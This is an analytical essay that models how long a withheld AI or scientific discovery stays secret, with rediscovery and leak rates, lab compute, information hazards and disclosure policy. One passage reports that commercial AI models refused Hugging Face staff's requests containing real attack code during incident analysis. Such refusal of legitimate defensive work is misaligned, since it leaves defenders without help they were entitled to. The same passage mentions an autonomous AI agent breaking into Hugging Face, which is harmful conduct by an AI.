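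At a constant rate of one proof every 47 years, the chance of a second within that time would be about one in 109,000. A constant rate is the wrong model because both companies had recently built AI systems capable of such work, which sharply raised the hazard for both at about the same time.

The release times do not show how far apart the discoveries were. OpenAI may have had its proof ready and published it when Anthropic's appeared, or each company may have known that the other was close. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), both companies had earlier announced, on 26 October, disproofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old assumption about how long certain problems take to solve.

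The solutions to these problems are also easier to rediscover than most secrets would be, because researchers had published precise statements of both questions decades ago and anyone who solved one could expect fame. A withheld method for training AI may be more like Ellis's idea, which nobody else was looking for.

### Whether similar AI systems search in similar places

The earlier calculation for correlated searchers may apply to AI systems from different companies, because the systems are trained on much of the same public text, and some are trained on each other's outputs. There is only indirect evidence of how similar their searches are.

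The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP share some ideas but differ at important steps, according to 张 (2026) in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a report for a Chinese science newspaper. 新智元 describes the routes as different. Different routes don't protect a finder who wants to keep the result itself secret. They matter more when the secret is a method, because a rival may reach the same goal without finding that method.

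The Reconstruction results suggest another kind of overlap. The pipeline combined ideas from four companies' models, and its proposals matched more than twice as often as the best single model's. But the share of papers with at least one match was nearly the same, at 57.1% compared with 55.1%. If the pipeline's matches had been spread randomly across papers, that share would have been about 80%. The extra matches were mostly on papers for which one model had already found the idea.

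So the same ideas seem to be easy or hard for all four models. This could be because the models generate ideas in similar ways, or because some ideas follow naturally from their references and any competent researcher would think of them. The tournament may also have strengthened the effect by favouring proposals that several models judged plausible. Comparing the models with human teams would help to separate these explanations, but Chen and colleagues did not do this. The duplicate reports that software maintainers now receive could have either of the first two causes.

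Vickers's formula for correlated searchers shows why this matters. Suppose two laboratories, each working alone, would take a year on average to find a result.

| Correlation ρ | Mean wait for the first discovery | Mean further wait for the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 8.5 months | 7 months |
| 0.9 | 11.2 months | 1.6 months |

A gap of about a month between two companies could therefore mean that both search very fast, or that both search slowly but in nearly the same way. If they are fast and independent, a third laboratory of equal ability should also take about a month, whatever kind of AI it uses. If they are slow but similar, a third laboratory with similar models is probably close behind, while one that works differently may need a year.

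The third laboratory must also have a good enough model. When AI does the searching, any lag in capability adds to the time to rediscovery, like the missing tool in the earlier example. Suppose a rival's models will reach the necessary ability in six months and will then find the result at a rate of 2 a year. The average wait is twelve months, and the rival cannot rediscover the result in the first six. Unreleased models found the weaknesses in cryptography, so a rival three to six months behind the public models is further behind the models that found them. But a weaker model can partly compensate by making more attempts, and human researchers can search too.

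## A worked estimate for one withheld AI insight

Suppose one of five comparable AI laboratories discovers a training method that halves the computing power a language model needs, and keeps it secret. Combining the earlier formulas gives an estimate of how long it will be before any of the other four gets the method.

Some inputs are better known than others. Measured inputs come from data, judged inputs come from expert opinion, and assumed inputs are numbers chosen for convenience in this example.

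| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals still searching | 4 | Judged |
| Rivals' relative computing power | Equal | Assumed |
| Time the field had already searched | 2 years | Judged |
| Prior for each searcher's rate | Gamma, a = 1, b = 10 searcher-years at today's rate | Assumed |
| Growth in computing power | Fourfold a year | Measured, roughly |
| Effect of computing power on the rate | Square root, so g = 0.69 a year | Assumed |
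| Leak rate | 0.5 a year | Assumed |
| Adoption lag | 3 months | Judged |

### What counts as the same method

The finder should first define what counts as a rival having the method, because the rate is undefined without that definition. In the example, a rival has the method once it has a tested, working training procedure that saves computing power by the same mechanism. An untested idea doesn't count, since laboratories discuss many ideas they never try.

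A broader definition would count any method that halves the computing power needed. More routes would then lead to success, so the prior should assume a higher discovery rate. With twice as many routes, b would be 5 instead of 10, and the final median would fall from 7.6 months to 6.3.

### Weighting the rivals

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has the best public figures on laboratories' computing power, given as equivalent numbers of Nvidia H100 chips. The last column below shows each laboratory's hazard rate relative to an average laboratory's, which is set at 1, assuming that the rate rises with the square root of computing power.

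| Laboratory | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Weight as a searcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.21 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 1.15 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 1.00 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 0.92 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 0.72 |

The example treats rival laboratories as equal, although the largest laboratory has nearly three times the computing power of the smallest. This simplification has little effect on the estimate. If OpenAI were the finder, the other four laboratories would count as 3.8 average searchers, and the final median would be 7.8 months. If SpaceXAI were the finder, the other four would count as 4.3, and the median would be 7.4 months.

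These figures include chips that serve customers rather than do research. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training that year and $2.7 billion on serving customers, so about 60% went to research and training. Applying those shares gives roughly 870,000 H100 equivalents for OpenAI's research and 720,000 for Anthropic's, a smaller gap than in the total figures. No similar split is available for the other three.

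The totals are uncertain too. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the Anthropic estimate relies mainly on a memo from OpenAI to its investors. In it, OpenAI said Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data centres, about three quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. The two ratios give Anthropic between 0.65 and 0.87 times OpenAI's weight, a range too narrow to matter here.

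Counting two smaller Chinese laboratories, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), would shorten the median to 7.3 months. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports figures from their stock-market filings. In year-long periods ending in 2025, MiniMax spent $141 million on computing power for research and training, and Z.ai spent $216 million. Under the square-root rule, the two together count as about 0.4 of an Anthropic.

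### How fast the inputs grow

At g = 0.69 the hazard rate doubles every year, which under the square-root rule requires computing power to quadruple every year. OpenAI's computing power grew at close to that rate in both 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's grew faster in 2025, from about 209,000 H100 equivalents to 1.19 million. The latest figures in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, from November 2026, are for spending, which is rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Capacity can grow faster than spending when chips get cheaper. World computing capacity grew more slowly, by a factor of 2.6 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

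Applying the square-root rule to the slowest and fastest of these rates gives g values of 0.48 and 0.87. The final median changes only from 8.1 to 7.3 months, so better data on computing power would hardly improve the estimate.

The square-root rule itself is much less certain. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four laboratories to estimate whether researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. In one version of their model, researchers can do so quite easily. In the other, progress depends on how many experiments a laboratory can run at nearly the scale of its best models, and researchers cannot make up for a shortage of these experiments. The number of such experiments never rises if the best models grow as fast as the computing power for research.

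The second version suggests that the hazard rate could be nearly constant for a method whose benefits appear only at full scale, and could rise faster than in the example for a method that works in small experiments. Whitfill and Wu's results don't settle which version is right. They had only 27 yearly observations, and they treated research computing power, which they call their coarsest variable, as a fixed third of training computing power.

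AI agents could make search effort grow faster. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month. If search effort at all five laboratories grew at that pace, the final median under the same square-root rule would be 4.3 months. That is an extreme case, since coding is only part of research and no budget can double every month for long.

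### The chance of rediscovery

The five laboratories searched for two years, but with less computing power than they have now. Counted at today's rate, their effort was

E = N × (1 − exp(−gT))/g = 5 × (1 − exp(−1.39))/0.69 = 5.4 searcher-years,

instead of ten. Adding one success and 5.4 searcher-years to the prior gives an updated gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate parameter 15.4. The average rate is now 2/15.4, or 0.13 a year for each rival.

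The M remaining rivals will put in M × (exp(gt) − 1)/g searcher-years by time t, again counted at today's rate. The chance that none of them has rediscovered the method by then is

S(t) = ((b + E)/(b + E + M(exp(gt) − 1)/g))^(a+1).

With a = 1, the time at which this chance has fallen to s is

t = ln(1 + g(b + E)(1/√s − 1)/M)/g.

This gives a median of 1.07 years for s = 0.5 and a 90th percentile of 2.76 years for s = 0.1. The earlier figure of 3.1 years was higher because it included the past two years at full weight, which overstated the problem's difficulty.

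### Leaks

Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) named leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting among the pressures that spread AI capabilities. Staff also take know-how with them when they change jobs, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that confidentiality agreements don't stop them from using general insights. These sources give good reason to include leaks in the estimate, but nobody has published a leak rate for AI methods. A rate of 0.5 a year means a 39% chance that a leak occurs within a year.

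If leaks and rediscovery are independent, the survival probability becomes S(t) × exp(−0.5t). The median survival time has no simple formula, but it can be found by computer or with a few rounds of trial and error.

| Time since the discovery | Chance still secret, rediscovery only | Chance still secret, with leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 87% | 77% |
| 6 months | 75% | 58% |
| 1 year | 53% | 32% |
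| 2 years | 22% | 8% |

With leaks included, the secret lasts a median of 7.6 months, and the 90th percentile is 22 months. A leak ends it in 42% of cases, and a rival rediscovers the method first in the other 58%.

### From the wait to the delay gained

Subtracting the three-month adoption lag, which is Epoch AI's rough estimate of the time for a new training run, leaves a median delay of 4.6 months and a mean of 7.4 months. There is a 23% chance that secrecy adds no delay.

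This assumes that a rival can use the method on the day it finds it. But a rival will probably find the method in an experiment, and will still need a full training run to benefit from it. By Denain and Wu's figures, only about 10% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing power for research and training went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. Most of the rest paid for experiments and other exploratory work. If the rival also needs a full training run, the lag cancels out, and the median delay gained is 7.6 months and the mean 10.1. For a training method, the true figure is probably nearer to these than to the lower ones.

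### When rivals learn that it can be done

The calculation so far assumes that rivals don't change their plans. A recent case in mathematics suggests how quickly they might. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) presents an AI-generated solution to a question about fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company heard rumours on 1 September that two of the Millennium Prize Problems had been solved. It then set AI agents to work on all the open ones. They solved Navier–Stokes on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started.

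One success in 88 hours corresponds to a hazard rate of about 100 a year, though a single case is weak evidence of the true rate. OpenAI gave a second reason for starting, a sudden, large improvement in its internal model's performance. The news and the improved model arrived together, so we can't tell from this case what effect the news would have had alone.

It is also unclear whether this was a rediscovery. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had made progress on the problem in August with Levent Alpoge, an Anthropic employee. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that word of their method reached OpenAI before it began work, which would mean the method leaked. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies any ties to other research. If OpenAI is right, rumours of success were enough to start a search that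 succeeded within days.

A finder can also set off a search by warning people. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) describes a laboratory that has evidence of a dangerous capability and can publish a warning without technical details. The warning helps defenders, but it also gives a rival reason to think the laboratory has advanced. The rival speeds up if it thinks this is likely enough and it still has a chance of catching up.

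Suppose 60% of laboratories with such evidence are advanced, and a rival finds it worthwhile to speed up if the chance that a laboratory is advanced is at least 50%. Suppose also that a laboratory gains 2 from giving a warning, and loses 2 from a rival's pursuit if it is advanced and 1 if it is not. Rivals then speed up after half of all warnings. If they sped up after every warning, advanced laboratories would gain nothing by warning and would keep quiet, so a warning would no longer be a sign of progress worth chasing.

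If rivals hear something after three months and their rates then triple, the median falls from 7.6 months to 5.3. If instead the finder issues a warning at three months and the rivals have only an even chance of responding, the median is 6.2 months. The factor of three is an assumption, and it would be far too small for a laboratory that had not been looking at all, as OpenAI apparently had not.

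### Changing one input at a time

Each row of the next table changes one input and keeps the others at their original values. Times are in months. The rows for two and eight rivals assume that the same laboratories and the finder were all searching during the previous two years.

| Change | Median, rediscovery only | 90th percentile, rediscovery only | Median, with leaks | 90th percentile, with leaks |
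|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9 | 33 | 7.6 | 22 |
| 2 rivals | 18.4 | 41 | 9.5 | 27 |
| 8 rivals | 9.3 | 27 | 6.1 | 19 |
| No growth in inputs | 24.9 | 130 | 9.5 | 34 |
| Rate doubles every 6 months | 9.3 | 21 | 6.4 | 17 |
| Leak rate 0.25 a year | 12.9 | 33 | 9.6 | 27 |
| Leak rate 1 a year | 12.9 | 33 | 5.3 | 16 |
| Prior average 1 a year (b = 1) | 6.6 | 21 | 4.7 | 15 |
| Prior average 0.01 a year (b = 100) | 37.2 | 64 | 13.6 | 38 |
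| Rivals' rates triple after 3 months | 7.0 | 19 | 5.3 | 15 |

The prior has the largest effect on the median, even when leaks are included. The two values in the table differ by a factor of 100, which is about how uncertain a finder could reasonably be about a new kind of problem. They change the median time to rediscovery from under seven months to more than three years. Including leaks removes much of that difference, because a secret that rivals would never have found can still leak.

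Doubling the leak rate cuts the median with leaks by 2.3 months, while doubling the number of rivals, the growth rate or the prior average cuts it by 1.2 to 1.5 months. The leak rate is also the only one of these that the finder can do much to change. Preventing every leak would raise the median from 7.6 months to 12.9.

### Testing such an estimate

Forecasts of computing power are the easiest part to check. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected capital spending of $155.1 billion for the first quarter. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the actual figure was $156.1 billion. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in April 2025, projected over a longer period that the leading company's computing power would grow fortyfold by December 2027, from about 500,000 H100 equivalents. Steady growth at that pace would have given about 1.4 million by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI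 is 1.74 million, with a 90% range that includes 1.4 million.

Forecasts of dates are a closer parallel. Epoch AI extended revenue trends to predict when Anthropic would overtake OpenAI. Its central estimate was August 2026, at about $43 billion a year, with a 90% range from February 2026 to April 2027. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at over $40 billion a year by late August, close to the forecast level. But Anthropic's revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter, while the trend of tenfold growth a year implied a rise of about 80% a quarter.

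A finder could record its expectations for a withheld method in the same form. In the example, it would record a 42% chance that a rival has the method within six months, 68% within a year and 92% within two years, along with the definition of the method and all the inputs. The Brier score is a standard way to score such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The one-year forecast would score 0.10 if a rival got the method within the year and 0.46 if none did.

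A handful of secrets could narrow down the prior, though one is too few to show whether the estimate was good. With leaks included, a finder using b = 1 would expect 83% of such secrets to end within a year, and one using b = 100 would expect 45%. If five independent secrets all ended within a year, the evidence would favour the first finder by about 20 to 1. Recording leaks and rediscoveries separately would improve the test, since a leak isn't evidence of how hard the problem was. The Navier–Stokes dispute suggests that people will sometimes disagree about which occurred.

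Publishing the forecast would reveal that there is a secret. The finder could instead leave a sealed, dated copy with an outside auditor who has agreed to keep it confidential. Rivals would have to do the same with their own unpublished methods. The auditor could then compare the dates, including those of methods that nobody else has found yet. Without the rivals' records, the test would measure only how long it takes somebody to publish.

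## When a delay justifies withholding

A finder needs more than an estimate of how long a secret will last to decide whether to keep it. People who favour publishing often argue that others are already searching for the result and will find it soon, so secrecy gains little time and publishing does little harm.

OpenAI faced this argument in 2019, when it withheld the largest version of its GPT-2 language model because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe how two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious person could easily do the same. But the students were repeating work OpenAI had already described. Shevlane and Dafoe note that many people may be able to rebuild a model from a research paper, while very few outside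 the field could have had the original insight.

Each step of the argument for publishing can fail in a similar way.

### Who else is searching

The people who would do harm with a discovery may not be among those searching for it. A finder can usually name rival laboratories, but most of them want to publish papers or sell products.

Bostrom (2011) argues in *Information Hazards* that an adversary has to search through a huge number of ways to do harm to find a good one. Anything that draws attention to a particularly effective method shortens that search, even if the method is already in the open literature. Bostrom calls this an *attention hazard*. An adversary may therefore be able to make a discovery and still have a hazard rate near zero, because it is working on something else.

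*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological weapons programme.

Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable and work harder on it. Lewis and colleagues think late attempts to suppress a result are the most dangerous. A public dispute over whether to release the result spreads the news and shows bad actors which approaches experts fear. A finder who decides early to withhold the result and says nothing avoids most of this risk.

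### How soon, and for whom

Some groups would rediscover a result sooner than others. Lewis and colleagues say that a finder can share an easily rediscovered result widely if the likely bad actors are few and highly sophisticated, because those actors probably have it or will find it anyway. If the bad actors are numerous and unsophisticated, publishing even an easy result can be risky, because many of them could never have found it alone.

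Shevlane and Dafoe reach a similar conclusion by considering when publication helps an attacker. It helps most if the attacker is capable enough to use the result but not to discover it. They call this the "Goldilocks zone".

The earlier formula for delay gained can show where that zone lies. Over a period of H years, publication gives a group with discovery rate λ and adoption lag ℓ an expected

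(exp(−λℓ) − exp(−λH))/λ

extra years of access. If λ is zero, this becomes H − ℓ. The table uses invented rates and a period of five years, and assumes that working code would let anyone use the result within a month.

| Group | Own discovery rate | Time needed to use a paper | Extra access from a paper | Extra access from working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State agency | 1 a year | 2 months | 10 months | 11 months |
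| Criminal group | 0.1 a year | 6 months | 41 months | 46 months |
| Amateurs | 0 | More than 5 years | None | 59 months |

A paper mostly helps the criminal group. Adding the code makes little difference to the agency or the criminals, but gives the amateurs nearly five years of access they would not otherwise have. A finder can therefore reduce the harm a good deal by publishing the paper without the code, provided that nobody else soon uses the paper to write similar code.

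A forum post written for Convergence Analysis, a research group, offers a quicker test, based first on how potent the information is and then on how "counterfactually rare" it is, meaning how few people have it or will soon have it anyway. If the information is potent but not rare, the post recommends trying to influence how people use it instead of trying to contain it. For example, everybody knows that nuclear weapons are possible, so governments now control nuclear materials.

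Counting the people who already know something works well for knowledge as widespread as the existence of the bomb. It works less well for knowledge that only some people have, because the count doesn't show who they are. Ten expert laboratories could all have a result that thousands of potential attackers lack. The distinction Lewis and colleagues draw is more useful in those cases.

The difficulty of a discovery also matters. Many harmful projects need several pieces of knowledge, and Lewis and colleagues argue that the hardest piece to discover is the most dangerous to release. That piece may be an unwritten skill or a general technique rather than the alarming result.

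### When the next finder faces the same choice

Even if other laboratories will soon find the result, attackers get it only if one of those laboratories publishes it or lets it leak. Shevlane and Dafoe think a researcher should ignore the likelihood that somebody else will publish and ask instead what the whole field should decide, because if every laboratory publishes on the grounds that another would, their own decisions make that prediction true.

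Suppose four other laboratories each have a hazard of 0.5 a year, and attackers working alone have a hazard of 0.1 a year. This example ignores leaks and the adoption lag.

| What the four laboratories do on finding the result | Average wait until attackers have it |
|---|---|
| All publish | 6 months |
| One publishes, three withhold | 20 months |
| All withhold | 10 years |

The first row is the usual argument for publishing, which is correct if the other laboratories would publish. The last row is the delay a field could achieve by agreement, though a single laboratory that refuses to join would cut it from ten years to less than two.

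Shevlane and Dafoe's question therefore suits a journal, a funder or a professional body, which can influence many laboratories at once. It suits a lone finder less well. If the others are going to publish, withholding gains six months, whatever rule the finder would like them to follow. A finder with some influence falls in between, since a well-known laboratory that withholds a result may persuade others to do the same.

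Bostrom suggests that secrecy may help a leader less when it is far ahead, because information may leak faster as the technological gap widens. Perhaps no country can use secrecy to keep its weapons more than about one generation ahead of its enemy's. If so, a laboratory that withholds one discovery after another might gain less from each.

### What publication costs and gains

If somebody else will publish in two weeks, publishing today does little harm, but it also does little good, because the people who would benefit need to wait only two weeks. Shevlane and Dafoe apply the same test to defenders as to attackers, asking whether they would have found the knowledge themselves or already knew of the danger. A short expected delay makes the decision less important, but it doesn't favour publication.

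As the Convergence Analysis post points out, a finder who stays silent can still publish later, but nobody can take back a published result. This favours waiting, and a finder who is unsure how dangerous a result is can use a month's delay to find out. Even at a rediscovery rate of 4 a year, there is a 72% chance that nobody else will rediscover the result in that month and the finder will still have the choice.

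The harms of secrecy are harder to express in a formula. Bostrom cites the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people with access to secrets gain status from them and so tend to see publication as a threat. Restrictions on information have often served special interests. Commey similarly argues that a laboratory earns money from controlled access whether or not the control makes anyone safer, so its preference is poor evidence of what would be best for society. Commercial motives can also lead to too little secrecy, because a company may release a model to weaken a competitor while other people are harmed by its misuse.

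Bostrom also worries that each convenient exception weakens the habit of truthful reporting that science depends on. He does not conclude that secrecy is always wrong. He leaves open whether societies should steer research away from dangerous areas or defend free inquiry despite the harm it can do.

### Using the time

A delay is most valuable when somebody uses it to prepare. Suppose attackers will cause a single loss of $100 million as soon as they can use a discovery, unless defenders repair the weakness first. Attackers would find it themselves at a hazard rate of 1 per year, and publication would give it to them within a month. The repair takes nine months and starts immediately.

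If the finder publishes, the attackers strike long before the repair is ready. Withholding the discovery gives a 47% chance that the repair comes first and, with future losses discounted at 5% a year, is worth about $48 million.

If nobody carries out the repair, the attackers still cause the loss, but about eleven months later on average. Secrecy is then worth about $4 million, all of it from postponing the loss. Even without the repair, the delay would be worth more if the attackers did new damage every month, because each month of delay would be a month without damage, though the damage would still begin when the delay ended.

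Secrecy can also delay work on a countermeasure. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralize, and withheld its genetic sequence because no treatment existed. Lewis and colleagues point out that this also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. Secrecy also delayed the discovery that the danger was smaller than it first appeared. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their tests contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

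In 2001, Australian researchers reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so critics feared that the paper would help someone overcome the smallpox vaccine. The Australian government considered publication safer, largely because another group might otherwise create a dangerous virus by accident. Some experts later credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs. Lewis and colleagues still think that publishing the mousepox work needs a stronger justification than publishing the toxin work, because the worst outcome from mousepox could threaten civilization, while the worst from the toxin was a new weapon of terror.

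How useful a delay is depends on whether a repair exists. Software makers can often write a fix within weeks and distribute it online. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a flaw in master-key locks, published by a researcher in 2003, which building owners could remove completely only by giving up master keys. Many misuses of AI exploit social habits, which are also hard to change. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice by phone, and people cannot easily stop trusting familiar voices.

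For this reason, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will reduce security more often in AI than in computer security. When no repair is possible, however, withholding makes sense only if the secret is likely to last a long time or if preventing harm even temporarily is valuable.

### Setting a deadline

A defender may also work more slowly if it knows that nobody will reveal the weakness. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) model this problem in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. A planner, such as CERT/CC, sets a protected period during which a flaw in a software maker's product stays secret. The length of that period affects the speed and quality of the maker's fix, so the planner cannot take the repair time as given.

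In an example with invented numbers, a fix costs the maker $6 million divided by the number of months it takes, so a faster fix costs more. Attackers do $3 million of damage in each month that they know about an unfixed flaw, and the maker bears a quarter of that. Attackers rediscover a secret flaw at a rate of 1 per year and learn about a disclosed one immediately.

| Deadline for disclosure | When the maker finishes the fix | Expected time attackers can use the flaw | Total cost |
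|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 months | 0.9 months | $3.9 million |
| 3 months | 3.0 months | 0.3 months | $3.0 million |
| 1 month | 2.8 months | 1.9 months | $7.7 million |

With no deadline, the maker works too slowly because its users bear most of the damage. A three-month deadline corrects this and gives the lowest total cost. A one-month deadline is worse than none because the maker finishes only slightly sooner and attackers have the published details for almost two months.

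If attackers rediscovered flaws three times as fast, the best time for the fix would fall to 2.2 months. But this maker would not meet any deadline shorter than 2.8 months, because it bears only a quarter of the damage. The planner would need another tool, such as making the maker pay for more of the damage.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a hacker, software makers and users. Releasing an update tells the hacker about the flaw, and some users decide that installing it isn't worth the trouble. Disclosure can therefore be the best policy only when the hacker could have searched for the flaw with little effort anyway. This agrees with Rescorla's condition that reporting a flaw is worthwhile only if rediscovery is likely enough.

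### Whom the delay affects

Commey models which groups a restriction delays. In this model, a *substitute* is any other way of getting a comparable capability. Sophisticated adversaries obtain substitutes at rate λS and defenders at rate λD.

Commey measures a group's access by adding up the time it spends with a substitute, and gives later time less weight. With a discount rate ρ, the expected total under restriction is

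λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)).

Discounted access rises with λ, so restriction gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when λS is greater than λD. At the baseline rates of λS = 0.95 and λD = 0.70, with ρ at 0.35 a year, adversaries have 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders have 1.90.

That result does not mean the laboratory should release the model, because release also helps people who had no substitute. After one year under restriction, 61% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute on average, so immediate release would raise access by 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders. It would raise access by nearly 100 points for opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other route.

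Release can also help adversaries more than defenders. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 per year (λS) and defenders at 1.5 per year (λD), so after a year release adds 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders. In another, adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, but release still helps them more because they get five times as much use from the model.

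Restrictions can affect defenders, as happened in July 2026 after an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but these refused requests that contained real attack code. The staff finished the analysis with an open-weight model on their own machines. Commey treats this only as an illustration, because nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how much time defenders lose to them.

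#### A head start for defenders

A finder can also tell selected defenders first and publish later. Such a head start succeeds if the defenders finish deploying their protection before adversaries get a substitute and before the release at time τ. Let the defenders finish at a rate μ. The calculation is the same as for a firm's chance of winning a patent race, except that it stops at time τ. It gives

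μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λS)τ)).

| Defenders' rate μ | Adversaries' rate λS | Time before release | Chance defenders finish first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 3 months | 42% |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 1 year | 70% |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | No release | 72% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 1 year | 84% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 year | 11% |
| 0.5 | 4 | No release | 11% |

Once the defenders have had a year, more time barely helps, because they have usually either finished or lost by then. Doubling their speed raises their chance of finishing first from 70% to 84%. In the last two rows, defenders take two years on average and adversaries take three months, so even permanent secrecy would rarely protect anyone.

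Commey's formula leaves out leaks from the selected defenders, which matter more for an idea than for a model on a guarded server. Adding a leak rate of one per year to λS would cut the chance in the second row from 70% to 56%. Telling more defenders protects more systems but probably raises that leak rate.

#### Four policies compared

In his full model, Commey compares permanent control, a head start for defenders, open weights with built-in safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. At his baseline values, the head start performs best, with an optimal length of 1.72 years. He warns against reading that figure as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed and the baseline values are illustrative.

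When few people would misuse the model, minimal restrictions are best, because safeguards would mainly hinder legitimate users. As misuse becomes more common, safeguarded weights become the best choice, and then a head start. Permanent control is best when misuse would be severe and adversaries are slow to find substitutes.

Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of values. Permanent control ranked first in 18% of them, a share that fell to 8% when he narrowed the ranges and rose to 32% when he widened them. Because these shares depend on the ranges he chose, they are not probabilities that a policy is right. The benefits of wider access affected the ranking at least as much as adversaries' speed did, so even a perfect estimate of the rediscovery rate would leave much of the decision unresolved.

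### Restricting findings or slowing the research

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026 also raised the question of whether laboratories should look for such results at all. The pause that VandeHei described would have stopped this work. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputes accounts that it asked for a pause.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports withholding details of a weakness in systems people already use when defenders need time to assess and fix it. But it opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. People trust a cipher because it has survived many attempts to break it, and AI adds a new way of testing ciphers. Goldwasser is a leading cryptographer and co-founded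 a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field.

Her argument is therefore compatible with the companies' decision to restrict the findings but defend the testing. Anthropic had published other results days earlier, on a quantum attack against certain lattice-based ciphers. According to Goldwasser, that attack would need astronomical resources to threaten any system in use, so publishing it let researchers study it without giving attackers a method they could use in practice.

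The case for a pause rests on theft. If a laboratory never makes a discovery, nobody can steal it. The competing-risks formula shows when that consideration should win. Suppose defenders would replace the weak cryptography at a rate μ without the research, and adversaries would find the weakness themselves at a rate λ. Defenders finish first with probability μ/(μ + λ). The research raises the defenders' rate to μ′, because people hurry once they know a weakness is real, but theft adds a leak rate κ to the adversaries' side. The research improves the defenders' chances if

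μ′/μ > (λ + κ)/λ.

The research must speed up the repair by a larger factor than it speeds up the adversaries. If λ and κ are both 0.5 a year, the research has to at least double the speed of the repair. Better security lowers κ and makes the condition easier to meet. The condition is hardest to meet when λ is small, meaning that adversaries had little chance of finding the weakness alone. Goldwasser's claim that discoveries cannot be contained is in effect a claim that λ is not small.

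Some evidence points to a large speed-up. If Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to replace their own cryptography in about three years, they must work about five times as fast to meet their new deadline of mid-2027. Other organizations know less about the danger and may respond less. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told organizations to assume that two of the most widely used kinds of cryptography could be at risk. After such a warning, defenders can start replacing their cryptography without knowing the method, because the replacement standards already exist.

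The end of June 2027 is a little under seven months after the companies' statement. If adversaries find the weaknesses at a rate of 0.5 a year, the secret has a 75% chance of lasting that long, and at 2 a year it has a 32% chance. For an organization that needs three years to replace its cryptography, the chances that the secret lasts long enough are 22% and 0.2% at those same rates.
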